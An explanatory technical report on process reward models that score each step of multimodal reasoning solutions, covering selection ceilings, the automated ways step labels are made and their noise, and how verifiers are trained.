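# Process reward models as test-time verifiers for multimodal reasoning, and how well they generalise

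## What is a process reward model and what is it for?

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a worked solution. Its main use at test time, when a model has finished training and is answering questions, is to choose among several attempts at the same problem. For example, a language model writes eight solutions, the PRM scores every step of each, and the user receives the solution whose steps score best. Researchers developed the method on text-only mathematics problems. Since 2025 they have also applied it to questions about images such as geometry figures, charts, science diagrams and visual puzzles.

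The method depends on a habit of current language models. They solve hard problems more often when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. A multimodal model, one that takes images as well as text, can reason in this way about a picture. Suppose a figure shows a triangle ABC with a right angle marked at B. The number 6 stands beside AB, and the number 10 beside AC, the long side opposite the right angle. The question asks for the area, and a model writes:

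1. The area of a right triangle is half the product of the two sides that meet at the right angle.
2. In the figure, those sides are AB = 6 and BC = 10.
3. Their product is 6 × 10 = 60.
4. The area is therefore 30.

Step 2 is wrong because 10 is the length of AC. BC is √(100 − 36) = 8, so the area is 24. A checker has to look at the figure to catch this error, because the formula and multiplication are correct and a right triangle could have short sides of 6 and 10.

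### The basic terms

A *policy model* writes solutions, and a *verifier* scores them. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action.) An *outcome reward model* (ORM) is a verifier that gives one score to the whole solution, while a *process reward model* (PRM) gives one to each step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines both for a problem p and a solution τ with steps τ₁ to τₙ. An ORM computes a single number r = R(p, τ). A PRM computes rᵢ = R(p, τ₁…τᵢ₋₁, τᵢ) for every step i, so its score for a step depends on the steps before it. In a multimodal problem, p includes the image.

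A good ORM would give the triangle solution a low score, while a good PRM would give step 1 a high score and step 2 a low one, showing where the error is. To compare whole solutions with a PRM, the user still has to combine the step scores into one number, for instance by averaging them.

*Best-of-N* means sampling N solutions from the policy model, which vary because sampling is random, and keeping the one the verifier scores highest. *Self-consistency*, or majority voting, takes the most common final answer among the same N solutions. It needs no verifier, so a verifier that cannot beat it is hard to justify. *Pass@1* is the accuracy of a single sampled solution and the baseline for both methods.

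In *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM with 8 billion parameters and used it to choose among eight solutions from InternVL2.5-8B, an open multimodal model of about the same size. InternVL2.5-8B's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 32.8 with a single solution (pass@1) to 41.2 with the PRM.

### The ceiling on selection

A verifier can only choose from the N solutions the policy model produced, so if all of them are wrong, its choice is wrong too. The accuracy of any method that picks from those solutions therefore cannot exceed pass@N, also called coverage, which is the share of problems on which at least one of the N solutions reaches the right answer.

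If a policy model solves any given problem 30% of the time, eight independent samples will all be wrong with probability 0.7⁸, or about 0.058. At least one will therefore be correct about 94% of the time. Picking a sample at random would still give 30% accuracy, but a perfect verifier would pick a correct sample whenever there was one, so in theory it could raise accuracy to 94% without any change to the policy model.

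Much of that gain is illusory, because 30% is usually an average over problems of very different difficulty. If the policy model solves half the problems 55% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, its pass@1 is still 30%, but its ceiling at N = 8 is only about 67%. If it always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest, the ceiling stays at 30% regardless of the number of samples. The curve 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ flattens as p rises, so any spread in difficulty lowers the average ceiling. This can happen with images because a policy model that reliably mistakes the 10 for the length of BC will do so in all eight solutions.

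*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026) tested a policy model, an adapted Qwen2.5-7B, on 441 hard geometry problems, using text descriptions of the figures. The model got 24.2% of single samples right. A verifier that picks one of eight samples can succeed only on problems where at least one sample is correct. If all the problems were equally hard for the model, that would be about 89% of them, but the measured share was 60.3%.

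A verifier can fall well short of the ceiling. Yue and Qu trained an outcome verifier and used its scores to weight a vote among the eight answers, which gave 37.9%. Doubling the samples to 16 raised the ceiling to 68.9% but the weighted vote only to 38.0%, because the verifier did poorly on problems with few right answers. When exactly one of the 16 solutions was right, Best-of-N selected it about 15% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick, so the verifier still usually preferred a wrong solution.

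The gap between generating a correct solution and selecting it widens with more samples. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 solutions per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of hard mathematics questions in text. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the best result from majority voting or a reward model rose from 40.50% to 41.41%.

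Coverage also depends only on final answers, not on the reasoning behind them. Random guessing on four-option questions gives a pass@8 of about 90%, since the chance of eight wrong guesses is 0.75⁸, or about 0.10. A high ceiling on a multiple-choice benchmark may therefore reflect a good deal of luck, and a verifier loses a point for rightly rejecting a lucky guess. In Yue and Qu's geometry problems, which ask for a number, a language model acting as critic judged the derivation sound in only 12 of 195 selected solutions with the right answer. The critic may have been too strict, since about 12% of its rejections depended on facts that the text description left open, but a right answer was still weak evidence of sound reasoning.

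### Text-only beginnings, 2021 to 2023

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced outcome verifiers for math word problems in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They collected 8,500 grade-school problems, the GSM8K dataset, and fine-tuned GPT-3 models to solve them. For each training problem, they sampled 100 solutions, labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. At test time, they sampled 100 solutions per problem and kept the one the verifier ranked highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one, so adding the verifier improved performance roughly as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size.

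The same experiments showed two problems that remain. First, accuracy rose with the number of samples up to about 400 and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a wide enough search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The second problem is that labels based on the final answer mark a solution as correct even when it reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

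Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic comparison of the two kinds of label in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. One of their models correctly counted the face masks a man uses in two days, even though its reasoning included the false claim that "there are 2 days in a day". To train a PRM, they asked people to mark the first major mistake in each solution, and counted every step before it as correct and every later step as incorrect. After cleaning, they had 1,560 labelled solutions.

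The step labels helped surprisingly little. With 96 solutions to choose from, majority voting got 22.3% of final answers wrong. Using a verifier to weight the vote reduced this to 14.8% with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM. Among solutions with the right answer, the share containing a faulty step was 11.4% for majority voting, 4.4% for the ORM and 3.5% for the PRM, though all three figures were very noisy. Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They guessed that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer internally. They warned that this might not hold outside mathematics, because in mathematics bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

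*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reached a different result with harder problems and far more labels. Its dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the project stopped at the first negative one. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM, since each of these contained at least one mistake that the PRM had missed.

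They then fine-tuned a PRM from GPT-4 and tested it on 500 MATH problems kept out of training. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems. It clearly beat both the ORM and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of samples. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting. On recent school and competition exams, published too late to be in the models' pretraining data, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

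Lightman and colleagues acknowledged that this comparison was not quite fair, because the two verifiers had learned from different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times as large and, unlike the PRM's, had not been selected to include misleading solutions. So they ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM supplied the labels instead of humans, and all the small verifiers trained on the same solutions. The verifiers trained on step labels still did better at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Uesato and colleagues to scale, arguing that a few step labels do about as well as many outcome labels, and that the advantage appears when step labels are plentiful.

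Few groups can pay for 800,000 human judgements, so most later PRMs were trained on labels that a program computes, typically by checking how often continuations from a step reach the known answer. Researchers are still looking for cheaper labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) derives them from the proof checker Lean and uses them to train a verifier for proofs written in ordinary language.

### What images add

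The first difference is that a multimodal verifier has to handle a wider range of inputs than a text-only mathematics verifier, which handles only sentences and formulas. *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (Ong, Pala and colleagues, 2025) trained its verifier on bar charts, infographics, everyday photographs, school science diagrams, arithmetic problems about simple rendered scenes, and abstract pattern puzzles. The seven benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used cover university subjects, five kinds of mathematics test, and logic puzzles. A verifier that does well on one of these may not do well on another.

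Images also introduce a second kind of mistake, the *perception error*, which is a step that misstates what the image shows, like step 2 of the triangle solution. Later steps can be reasoned correctly and still carry the wrong number forward. In the training data of Ong and colleagues, 86% of the steps labelled wrong were perception errors. That probably overstates the usual share, because their solutions describe the image before reasoning about it, they discarded everything after the first wrong step, and about two-thirds of the samples were pattern puzzles. But even a much smaller share would be a serious problem for a verifier that judges mainly by how the text reads.

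Some researchers have built PRMs to address this weakness. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes training data made by inserting misread figure details into correct solutions. The PRM in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) extracts each claim a response makes about an image and checks it against the image.

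PRMs also provide rewards for training a policy model, but this report covers their use at test time, when the policy model does not change.

At test time, a verifier often has to score material unlike its training data. The problems may cover different topics, or the solutions may come from a policy model other than the one that produced the training solutions, which is called *generator shift*. For example, Wang and colleagues trained VisualPRM on solutions from InternVL2.5 models, then also used it to rank solutions from MiniCPM-V2.6 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

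*Domain shift* occurs when the verifier scores problems that differ from its training problems in subject, image type, difficulty or language. Ong and colleagues deliberately created one by leaving advanced mathematics out of the training data and then testing on it.

Both are common in practice, because people download a verifier once and replace their policy models every few months. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) recommends re-measuring a verifier's error rates whenever the policy model changes, at least where safety depends on them. Liu and colleagues conclude from their survey of reward models for reasoning that many still perform poorly outside their training distribution, especially those that output a score without a written critique.

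## How are step labels made without human annotators?

People label multimodal solutions by hand mostly for test sets. To build VisualProcessBench, which measures how well verifiers find errors, Wang and colleagues had 13 graduates mark 26,950 steps in three days. Each annotator cost about $37 a day, or roughly five cents per label. At that rate, labelling the 2 million steps of their training set by hand would have taken about 2,900 person-days and cost over $100,000. Adding a new subject would have required hiring annotators again.

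Researchers use programs to label the training steps. A program can complete a solution many times from each step and count how many completions succeed, search for the step after which none succeed, insert an error at a known step, or use a stronger model to judge the steps. The labels from these methods differ in what they mean and how they go wrong.

### Counting successful continuations

The most common method needs a problem whose final answer is on file. The program cuts a solution off after step i and has a model finish it many times from there. The *Monte Carlo estimate* for step i is the fraction of these continuations that reach the right answer:

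mcᵢ = (continuations from step i that reach the right answer) ÷ (all continuations from step i)

The usual rule labels step i correct if mcᵢ > 0, which means that at least one continuation succeeded.

In the triangle problem, where the right answer is 24, step 1 only states the area formula, so a model that continues from there still has to read the figure. If it reads the figure correctly and reaches 24 in 10 of 16 continuations, mc₁ is 0.625 and step 1 counts as correct. Step 2 says that BC = 10. If the model accepts this and arrives at 30 in all 16 continuations, mc₂ is 0 and step 2 counts as incorrect, and the same will probably happen to steps 3 and 4. The program labels each step only by the final answers of its continuations and never compares "BC = 10" with the figure.

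Wang and colleagues trace the method to two projects on text-only mathematics, Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM (both 2024). They applied it to images on a large scale to make VisualPRM400K, the training set for VisualPRM. Its questions come from an existing collection, MMPR v1.1, and cover mathematics, science diagrams, charts, documents and general questions about pictures. InternVL2.5 models wrote four solutions per question. Wang and colleagues split each solution into at most 12 steps, merging steps where there were more, and sampled 16 continuations from every step, more than 30 million in total. The dataset contains about 400,000 solutions with 2 million labelled steps, and about 10% of the steps are incorrect.

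In one sample from the dataset, the image is a letter containing the date "11/20", and the question asks what date the document mentions. The first step only announces a plan, and its estimate is 0.0625, or one success in 16. Two more steps with little content get 0.1875 and 0.125. The step that finds "11/20" in the letter and interprets it as November 20 gets 0.5625. The last step, which gives "11/20" as the final answer, gets 0 and so counts as incorrect. The most likely reason is that the reference answer is worded differently, such as "November 20", in which case the step was marked incorrect for its format rather than for a mistake.

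### How noisy the labels are

Let p be the probability that one continuation from a given step reaches the reference answer. With 16 independent continuations, the step is labelled "correct" with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. It is reasonable to assume independence because the continuations are separate random samples from the same starting point. However, the label depends on p rather than on whether the step is true, and p can be high for a false step or low for a true one.

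If the model guesses after a wrong step in a question with four answer options, p is 0.25, and the chance that at least one of 16 continuations reaches the right answer is 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or about 99%. The wrong step is therefore almost always labelled "correct". Pure guessing is an extreme case, since a model that has written down a wrong number will often calculate with it and choose the option that fits. But even if only one continuation in ten guesses and the others all fail, p is 0.025, and a third of such wrong steps are still labelled "correct". On open-ended questions, a capable model can cause the same problem by noticing the mistake and recovering. If it does so 5% of the time, 56% of the wrong steps are labelled "correct".

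A correct step can also get the label "incorrect". On a hard problem, a model may succeed only 5% of the time even from a sound step, in which case all 16 continuations fail with probability 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%. The opening sentence of the letter solution came close to this. If its true p is 0.0625, a second run would find no success about 36% of the time. Misread images can cause the same error. If the model consistently misreads the 10 in the triangle figure as the length of BC, every continuation from the correct step 1 ends at 30, and step 1 gets a bad label because of a later mistake.

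Sampling more continuations makes sound steps less likely to be rejected but wrong steps more likely to pass. With 64 continuations, the sound step on the hard problem gets the wrong label only 4% of the time, but the wrong step with p = 0.025 passes 80% of the time instead of 33%. A stricter threshold has the opposite effect. If more than a quarter of the continuations must succeed (at least 5 of 16), a wrong step followed by pure guessing among four options passes 37% of the time instead of 99%, but the sound step on the hard problem almost never passes.

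When Wang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to 0.25, the average accuracy of answers chosen by the resulting verifier fell from 41.1 to 40.0, and its score for judging steps against human labels fell from 62.0 to 60.2. On their data, then, rejecting sound steps seems to do slightly more harm than letting errors through. Many errors may still get through, though. Human annotators marked 29% of the steps in VisualProcessBench incorrect, while the program marked only 10% incorrect in VisualPRM400K. The two sets contain solutions by different models to different questions, so the gap doesn't measure the noise in the program's labels, but accepting wrong steps that led to correct answers by luck would produce a gap in that direction.

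### Searching for the first error

If a solution cannot recover after its first error, a program can find that error by binary search instead of testing every step. It tests the middle step, discards the half that cannot contain the first error, and repeats. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* uses this method for most of its DualMath-1.1M dataset.

Suppose an eight-step solution has a wrong final answer and goes wrong at step 6. The search runs as follows:

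1. The program samples 16 continuations from step 4. At least one reaches the right answer, so the first error must be in steps 5 to 8.
2. It samples 16 continuations from step 6. None succeeds, so the first error must be step 5 or step 6.
3. It samples 16 continuations from step 5. At least one succeeds, so the first error is step 6.

Steps 1 to 5 are labelled "correct" and steps 6 to 8 "incorrect". The search took 48 continuations, whereas testing all eight steps would have taken 128. The saving grows with the number of steps, because doubling that number adds only one test.

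One misleading test can spoil many labels. If step 4 is sound but the model succeeds from it only 5% of the time, all 16 continuations fail in 44% of cases. The program then looks for the error in steps 1 to 4, never tests steps 5 to 8, and marks at least one sound step as wrong. If a continuation from step 6 reaches the right answer by luck, the program places the first error too late, at step 7 or 8. Because the final answer is wrong, the program always picks some step as the first error and cannot report that it found none.

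The URSA project, which produced DualMath-1.1M, ran this search on about 553,000 wrong solutions from its own model, URSA-8B. The search took about 20 hours on 16 H100 GPUs. The researchers then added about 180,000 solutions with the right answer and marked every step in them correct, so any faulty reasoning in those solutions was also labelled correct. They give the total as 773,000, although the two rounded figures add up to 733,000.

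*MM-PRM* (2025) uses the more elaborate version of the search from OmegaPRM. Its program stores partial solutions and their success rates in a tree, so it can keep exploring different lines of reasoning on the same problem instead of searching one finished solution and moving on. It started with 10,000 school mathematics problems with images, half of them multiple choice. Using up to 1,000 continuations per problem, it produced about 747,000 step labels, or 75 per problem. Generating many labels per problem mainly reduces the need for problems with reliable answers, which are harder to collect than continuations, but it also means that all the labels come from only 10,000 different questions.

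### Keeping the fraction, or keeping only agreed labels

Under the rule mc > 0, a step with one success in 16 gets the same label as a step with 16 in 16. *MM-PRM* instead trains the verifier to predict the fraction of successes, called a *soft label*. A step followed by pure guessing on four options then gets about 0.25 instead of "correct". A sound step on a hard problem gets about 0.05, which is lower than the guess, but when a verifier ranks several solutions to one problem, the difficulty is the same for all of them.

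*MM-PRM* compared verifiers trained on soft and hard labels, using 500 test problems of the same kind. Each verifier chose among 16 solutions by averaging their step scores. The one trained on soft labels picked a right answer 43.0% of the time. The one trained on hard labels did so 34.4% of the time, barely better than the 33.9% accuracy of a single solution. Soft labels also did better under the five other ways of combining step scores that the study tried, though in one case by only 0.6 points.

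Hard labels failed surprisingly badly here, given that VisualPRM learned from hard labels and did improve answers. The question format may partly explain the difference, because half of the training problems in *MM-PRM* are multiple choice, where a threshold of 0 is least reliable. But the two projects differ in many other ways, and nobody has isolated the effect of question format.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Athena*, try to reduce the noise by having a strong model and a weak model each continue the solution from a given step, and keeping the step's label only when both models lead to the same one. In their example, a question about two perfect squares that differ by 133, a solution wrongly factorises 133 as 13 × 10. The strong model continues from there, gets numbers that are not whole, corrects the factors and reaches the right answer, so the faulty step is labelled correct.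 The weak model continues with the wrong factors and fails. On other problems, the weak model fails even when the steps before its continuation are correct.

A test on 50 text-only problems with human step labels from PRM800K compared labels from a weak model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and a strong one, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, sampling eight continuations per step. The weak model's labels were right 78.2% of the time and the strong model's 83.4%, but the labels on which both agreed were right 94.1% of the time. The sample is small, but the improvement is large and makes sense, because the models agree that a step is correct only when even the weak one can reach the right answer from it, and that a step is incorrect only when even the strong one fails.

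The filter discards the steps on which the models disagree, including many sound steps on hard problems, so the remaining steps probably lean towards clear cases. Agreement also doesn't help when both models are guessing, because they can both be right by chance. Wang, Liu and colleagues deal with that separately by turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones before any solutions are written.

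For their multimodal data, they used the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL as the weak model and the 72-billion-parameter version as the strong one. They kept only about 5,000 samples, but these were enough to train a competitive verifier. Producing them took 1/45 of the GPU time needed to label 300,000 samples with the ordinary method.

### Inserting a misreading

All these methods try to locate mistakes the policy model has already made, but they don't distinguish misreadings of the image from errors in reasoning. URSA adds another 302,000 samples to DualMath-1.1M by inserting misreadings into correct solutions. Labelling these samples requires no continuations because the position of each misreading is already known.

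Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash model inserted an error into the solution in three stages. It first identified where the solution used details from the image. It then replaced one of these details with a similar but wrong one, and finally continued the solution from the altered detail to a wrong answer. The instructions forbade words such as "misread" or "incorrect", which would have given the error away.

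In one example, the image shows the curve of a cubic function y = ax³ + bx² + cx + d, and the task is to find the four coefficients. The correct solution uses the points (−3, −8), (−2, 1), (−1, 2) and (0, 1) from the curve, which give a = 1, b = 2, c = 0 and d = 1. Gemini changed the first point to (−3, −7) and from there worked out a = 5/6, b = 3/2, c = −1/3 and d = 1. The step that lists the points gets the label "incorrect", and so does every later step.

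The algebra in those later steps is correct, because the new coefficients fit the altered points exactly. The label "incorrect" therefore covers both steps that are wrong and steps that build on something wrong. This is sensible for choosing answers, because a solution that starts from a false reading should not be chosen, however good its algebra is. It is less suitable for teaching a verifier to tell the two kinds of error apart.

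The other limitation is that Gemini generated these misreadings, so they may not resemble the ones policy models make. The labels also depend on Gemini following its instructions, since it both wrote the faulty solutions and marked their steps. The samples still seem useful, because the verifier chose answers less well when trained without them.

### Asking a stronger model

A better model can also judge whether each step is correct. Ong and colleagues labelled VL-PRM300K this way. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote five solutions per question. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, then went through each solution in order, wrote an assessment of each step, and stopped at the first step it judged incorrect.

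They also computed Monte Carlo estimates from 16 continuations per step, but used them only to check solutions in which o4-mini had approved every step. If the estimates conflicted with that approval, they removed the solution. This excluded 13,153 of the 78,844 approved solutions, or about 17%. Solutions in which o4-mini found an error stayed in the dataset regardless of the estimates.

The two methods disagreed far more on incorrect samples, where their labels matched only about 20% of the time. Most of this disagreement may come from the questions. About 88% of the samples with an error are RAVEN puzzles, in which the solver must pick the missing tile of a pattern from eight candidates. If a model guesses after a wrong step, its chance of at least one correct answer in 16 tries is 1 − 0.875¹⁶, or 88%. With a threshold of 0, one correct answer is enough for the Monte Carlo method to label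 the step correct, so it would agree with a correct judge on only about 12% of the errors, which is not far from the observed 20%.

This does not prove that the judge, o4-mini, is right. It found an error in 97% of GPT-4.1's RAVEN solutions, and without human labels on the same steps, we can't tell whether GPT-4.1 misdescribed nearly every puzzle or o4-mini wrongly rejected many of the solutions.

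Ong and colleagues trained verifiers on both kinds of label, and the judge's labels gave substantially better results than Monte Carlo labels with a threshold of 0. The judge's labels still did better when the threshold was raised to 0.5 or 0.9. Noise in the Monte Carlo labels may explain why no threshold would work well on such puzzles. A low threshold accepts wrong steps when a lucky guess reaches the right answer, while a high one rejects sound steps whenever GPT-4.1 seldom solves the puzzle from there. The result is therefore weaker evidence about geometry problems that ask for a number, where lucky guesses are rare and Monte Carlo labels should be more accurate.

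A judge model's mistakes end up in the verifier's training data. For example, a judge that misreads a certain kind of diagram will label a solution step correct when it contains the same misreading.

### Labelling without a known answer

Monte Carlo estimation and binary search both need a known correct answer, as does the check that Ong and colleagues applied to their judge. This requirement excludes most images and questions. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) avoids it by asking a judge many times. The paper covers only text mathematics, so its results suggest that the approach may work with images but don't show that it does.

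Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct generated eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then checked each solution 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step became its label. To test these labels, the researchers marked 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's verdicts. The majority verdict matched their marks on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

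If the 16 checks had independent errors and each was right 76% of the time on every step, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. The vote's measured accuracy was 89%, which suggests that the model tends to repeat the same mistake on roughly a tenth of the steps, and more votes will not correct those. This matters for images because a model that misreads a figure in one check may well misread it in all 16.

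A verifier trained on the majority labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, a text-only test of finding the first wrong step, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single checks. It also beat the 66.4 scored by a verifier trained on labels from a judge that had seen the right answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that knowing the answer biased the judge towards approving flawed steps when the final answer was right and rejecting sound steps when it was wrong. The difference of 1.1 points is small, but it suggests that knowing the answer helps a judge less than one would expect.

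The method works without a judge much stronger than the model that writes the solutions. When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct checked its own solutions, majority voting still raised the trained verifier's score from 61.8 to 65.1.

### The multimodal datasets compared

| Dataset | Source problems | Solution writer | Labeller | Size | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPRM400K | Mathematics, science, charts, documents, general pictures | InternVL2.5 models | 16 continuations from every step | 400,000 solutions, 2 million steps | About 10% of steps |
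| DualMath-1.1M, binary search | Mathematics | URSA-8B | 16 continuations from each step tested | 773,000 solutions | About three-quarters of solutions |
| DualMath-1.1M, inserted misreadings | Mathematics, including charts and function graphs | Gemini-1.5-Flash, altering correct solutions | Gemini-1.5-Flash, from the place of the insertion | 302,000 solutions | All solutions |
| VL-PRM300K | Mostly pattern puzzles, plus charts, infographics, photographs, school science and simple arithmetic | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini, with a Monte Carlo check on approved solutions | 290,000 solutions, 1.32 million steps | 17% of steps, 77% of solutions |
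| *MM-PRM* data | 10,000 school mathematics problems | A fine-tuned InternVL2.5-8B | Tree search with continuations | 747,000 step labels | Labels are fractions |
| Athena-5K | Mathematics, science, documents, and text-only mathematics | InternVL2.5, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5 models | Agreement between a weak and a strong model | About 5,000 solutions | A minority of steps |

The shares of incorrect steps are hard to compare because the datasets treat the steps after a first error differently. VisualPRM400K labels each of these steps, whereas VL-PRM300K drops them, so each flawed solution in VL-PRM300K contributes only one incorrect step. The 17% for VL-PRM300K is also an average over the RAVEN puzzles, where 32% of steps are incorrect, and everything else, where about 4% are. Most of the errors used to train a verifier on this dataset therefore come from abstract patterns,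 and comparatively few come from charts or photographs.

Dataset size can also mislead. The *MM-PRM* data has more than a third as many step labels as VisualPRM400K, but all of them come from 10,000 problems. Athena-5K is tiny, but it is the only one of these sets with solutions from several unrelated model families. The others mostly expose a verifier to the patterns of a single model or family, including its typical wording and mistakes.

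## How does a verifier learn to score a step?

Once researchers have step labels, they take a model that can already answer questions about images and fine-tune it to predict those labels. A *discriminative verifier* directly outputs the probability that a step is correct. A *generative verifier* writes out a check of the solution before giving a verdict.

Not everyone uses the names this way. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) calls its verifier "generative" because it is a language model that outputs a label as its next token (a word or piece of a word), even though it doesn't write out a check of the step.

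### Predicting a plus or a minus

Wang and colleagues format each VisualPRM training example as a conversation. The first message contains the image, the question and the first step, and each later message adds one step. After every message, the model must reply "+" or "−". The URSA project instead puts a special token after each step and trains the model to classify the step at that token.

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. To turn the logits for "+" and "−" into a step score, the program computes

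p = e^(z₊) ÷ (e^(z₊) + e^(z₋))

If z₊ is 2.0 and z₋ is 0.5, the step scores 0.82. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses the same calculation with the words "correct" and "incorrect".

Training reduces a quantity called the *binary cross-entropy loss*, which is large when the model confidently predicts the wrong label. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* gives it for a solution with n steps, where yᵢ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one:

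L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Take a three-step version of the triangle solution. Step 1 gives the area formula (+), step 2 misreads BC as 10 (−), and step 3 concludes that the area is 30 (−). Suppose that early in training the verifier scores these steps 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their losses are:

- Step 1: −ln 0.9 = 0.105
- Step 2: −ln(1 − 0.6) = 0.916
- Step 3: −ln(1 − 0.3) = 0.357

The total loss is 1.378, and two-thirds of it comes from step 2, so training adjusts the score for "BC = 10" most strongly. If the scores later reach 0.95, 0.10 and 0.10, the loss falls to 0.262. The loss doesn't include the reason step 2 is wrong. The model can reduce the loss by comparing the step with the figure, or by learning which phrases tend to appear in faulty solutions.

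Unbalanced labels also affect the scores. About 90% of the steps in VisualPRM400K are labelled correct, so a verifier that gave every step 0.9 would have an average loss of only 0.33 per step, even though it could not tell any two solutions apart. This imbalance may be why VisualPRM's scores are high. *VRPRM* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compares VisualPRM with its own verifier, using VisualPRM's official cut-off for a correct step, which is 0.85 rather than 0.5. High scores do no harm when a user only ranks solutions, but a score of 0.8 from such a verifier doesn't mean the step is 80% likely to be correct.

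### Scoring every step in one pass

These models process text from left to right, and what they compute at each position depends only on the text and images up to that point. The prediction after step 2 can therefore use the image, the question and steps 1 and 2, but not step 3. Running the model once over a whole solution, called a forward pass, produces a prediction at every position. The program uses the predictions at the end of each step, so it can score a ten-step solution in one pass instead of ten.

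In the conversation format, the text before a later step includes the verifier's replies to earlier steps. Generating those replies would require the verifier to work through the steps one at a time. Wang and colleagues avoid this by filling in "+" as the reply to every step and reading the probability the model assigns to each "+". *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* fills in "correct" in the same way.

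The shortcut may make a verifier trained on conversations with the real labels too lenient towards steps that build on an earlier error. When the verifier reaches step 3 of the triangle solution, the conversation shows a "+" for step 2, where the training conversations would have had a "−".

### Value, advantage and correctness

Researchers can train a verifier to predict a step's value, advantage or correctness. *Value* is the chance that a solution continued from that step will reach the right answer. *Advantage* is how much the step changed that chance. *Correctness* is whether the step is true and follows from what came before.

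In the original four-step triangle solution, step 3 is the multiplication 6 × 10 = 60. Suppose no continuation from step 2 or step 3 reaches the right answer. Step 3 then has a value of 0, the lowest possible. Its advantage is also 0, which is neutral, because the chance of success was already 0 before the step. The arithmetic is correct. The step's label would therefore be "−" for value, "=" for advantage and "+" for correctness.

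Under strict assumptions, value and correctness give the same label. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) defines a step as correct if at least one correct solution contains it, and assumes that a solution with an incorrect step never reaches the right answer. A step is then correct exactly when its value is above 0, the rule Wang and colleagues use for their labels. Lucky guesses violate this assumption, so *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) sensibly combines Monte Carlo estimates, which measure value, with a judge model's assessment of the step itself.

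Wang and colleagues trained one version of VisualPRM on value and another on advantage. The value version learns the usual "+" and "−" labels. The advantage version predicts "+", "=" or "−" depending on whether the success rate rose, stayed the same or fell. Its step score is the probability of "+" minus the probability of "−". Each version chose among eight solutions from InternVL2.5-8B by averaging the step scores. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 41.1 with the value version, 37.4 with the advantage version and 32.8 with a single solution.

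The value version also did better on VisualProcessBench, with a macro-F1 of 62.0 against 55.0. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct steps and one for incorrect steps, and random guessing gets 50. Each F1 score combines the share of the verifier's labels for that class that are right with the share of the class's steps that it finds. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the advantage version, because the human labels record whether a step is correct rather than whether it helped.

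Wang and colleagues blame noise in the labels, and a calculation supports this explanation. Suppose a step leaves the chance of success unchanged at 15%. Two estimates from 16 continuations each will still differ about 80% of the time, so chance alone will usually make the step look helpful or harmful. The value label is much more stable, since at least one of 16 continuations succeeds 93% of the time. In the letter example from VisualPRM400K, the estimate fell from 3 in 16 to 2 in 16 after a step consisting only of the words "Steps broken down:", so a difference of one continuation gave an empty step a negative advantage.

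*Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues for scoring steps in text-only mathematics by advantage, the change a step makes to the chance of success. It proposes measuring this change with continuations from a different model than the one the verifier guides. Searching with these verifiers was more than 8% more accurate than searching with outcome verifiers, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. The comparison was with outcome verifiers rather than value-based PRMs, so it doesn't contradict the VisualPRM result.

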